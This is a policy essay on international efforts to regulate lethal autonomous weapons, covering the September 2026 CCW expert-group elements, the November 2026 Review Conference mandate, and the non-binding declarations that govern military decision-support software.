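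Part of this case is convincing. Existing law probably forbids the drone over the town, because an attacker may not use a weapon that it cannot direct at military objectives. A new treaty would not help against an army that ignores existing law. A badly written rule could also do harm. If a person had to approve every engagement, a ship could not defend itself against several missiles at once, and an army might replace a guided weapon that recognises tanks with shells that cannot recognise targets. Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent.

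These points count heavily against a rule that requires approval of every attack, but much less against the ICRC's limits. Those limits would still let a ship defend itself automatically, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature. The ICRC also thinks that existing law leaves questions open and that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. IHL requires an attacker to limit a weapon's effects but doesn't say how far ahead the attacker must be able to foresee them, so an army under pressure can interpret the requirement loosely. The ICRC (2026) warns that armed forces are already loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and against what.

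States can agree on non-binding guidance sooner than on a treaty, revise it when the technology changes, and include details that no government would accept as binding. It works best with armed forces that already want to be careful, because a defence minister who believes that the risks of moving slowly outweigh those of imperfect software can ignore it without breaking any law.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

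On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the expert group adopted by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The text creates no new obligations. Any of the Convention's 128 parties could have blocked it, so it shows what even the most reluctant military powers would accept.

The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. An earlier version, which Sari (2026) quotes, described weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on record shortly before the adoption that the group understood the final wording to classify systems by what they can do, whatever their makers designed them for. A drone that can attack alone therefore seems to be covered even if current orders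 require the operator to approve each strike. This would make it harder for an army to avoid the rules by adding an approve button.

The description excludes a weapon that engages a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, which the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general category, such as any tank in the valley. This distinction is sensible if an officer has really studied the formation. But if decision-support software proposes the formation and she confirms it in 20 seconds, she has formally determined the target, and the weapon may fall outside the description even though nobody actually made that judgement.

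The wording on the human role changed during the talks. In December 2025, the expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026, the Chair and the delegate of Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" clearly applies only to the judgement. A state could argue that software supplies the control, for instance by keeping a drone inside a set area. Human Rights Watch reads the text differently, and in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) it welcomes an affirmation that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

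That affirmation helps the human-centred approach by making it harder to argue that a machine could comply alone. It doesn't settle how much judgement a person must exercise or when. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard, does not require constant direct control and allows autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On this reading, an officer who approved the drone's radio profile at dawn might have done everything the text requires.

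The group also weakened the requirements that would have given officers or engineers the information they need. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC saw as a way to put into practice the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. The final text drops all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States among others. By the Chair's account, the text still requires that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". On 3 September, the day before the group adopted the text, he explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would only ensure that they can. It matters who can, because an engineer with a week and the source code may be able to understand an effect that an officer with only a screen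 cannot.

Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development also disappeared, along with ethical considerations. Designers partly decide what an officer can know and do, so a rule that applies only when she uses the weapon does not cover those earlier decisions. However, the Chair's summary still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

Restating law in a non-binding text is hard. Some states rejected "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but the Chair feared that "should" would make existing obligations look optional, so he deleted the paragraph. According to Austria, it dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

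Judging by these changes, the text mostly restates existing law and adds a general requirement of control and judgement. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the group's report does little more than reiterate IHL. Austria found its ambition "quite below our expectations" but still wanted to use it as a basis for negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

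The UN conference ended on 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group, which will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form. It could be a binding protocol or a political document. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's account that participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The new mandate is a small step forward from the previous one, which asked the group only to consider and formulate elements.

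The mandate's subject may matter as much as its legal form. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. A state that opposes new prohibitions can argue that this covers little more than explanations of existing law. States that want the ICRC's bans will have to argue that a ban implements IHL or that it counts as one of the other measures.

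The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or would accept one. Ukraine's position weakens the argument that only countries at peace can accept such rules, because it is fighting a war in which drones are central.

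Most states want to go further. By September, 76 had backed negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty during the conference. Anews reports that in October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The year before, the General Assembly had asked the Convention's parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to joining a treaty, and under the Convention's consensus rule a single objection can block a decision.

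The General Assembly decides by vote, so supporters could negotiate a treaty there without the consent of every military power. States did this with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's bans in full but would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. It could still influence companies that want to sell to its members, and it would protect officers in its members' armies from orders to use a weapon they cannot predict. Supporters will have to decide after 2028, if not sooner, whether such a treaty is better than a weaker text that the main users of these weapons would accept.

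### What covers decision support

Even the strictest treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only advises a human, such as a program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve as targets. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) warns that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons may cause people to overlook such software, although its use could lead to many more civilian deaths.

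Strict rules for weapons alone could even make this worse. If a treaty barred the drone from attacking buildings by itself, the army could buy a program that produces the same list of buildings from the same radio traffic. An officer could then approve each building in 20 seconds before an ordinary missile destroys it. The army would have complied with the treaty, but the taxi office would be no safer. Existing IHL would still apply to the officer, but it has no rules specific to her software.

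The international texts that cover decision support are not binding. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, deals with military AI in general. In it, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect views, which led to the ICRC's submission of April 2025. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva. As recommendations, such resolutions can keep the subject on the agenda, but they do not oblige an army to give an officer more time to decide.

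The most practical wording is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The endorsing states agreed that militaries should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Militaries should also give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are close to a rule about what a person must be able to know and do. But every commitment is worded as a "should", and nobody checks whether the states keep it.

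The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The summits bring governments together with companies and researchers, which is useful because many of the choices that matter for decision support are made during design. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission launched at the first summit, takes this as its theme. The summits' declarations are not legally binding. Only about a third of the states attending in A Coruña endorsed the declaration adopted there, and the United States and China were not among them.

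A non-binding text can still have legal consequences. States can copy its wording into orders that their soldiers must obey. It may also affect what a court or an investigator expects of states. A government that has publicly promised to train its staff against automation bias will struggle to argue, after a strike on a taxi office, that nobody could have foreseen the problem.
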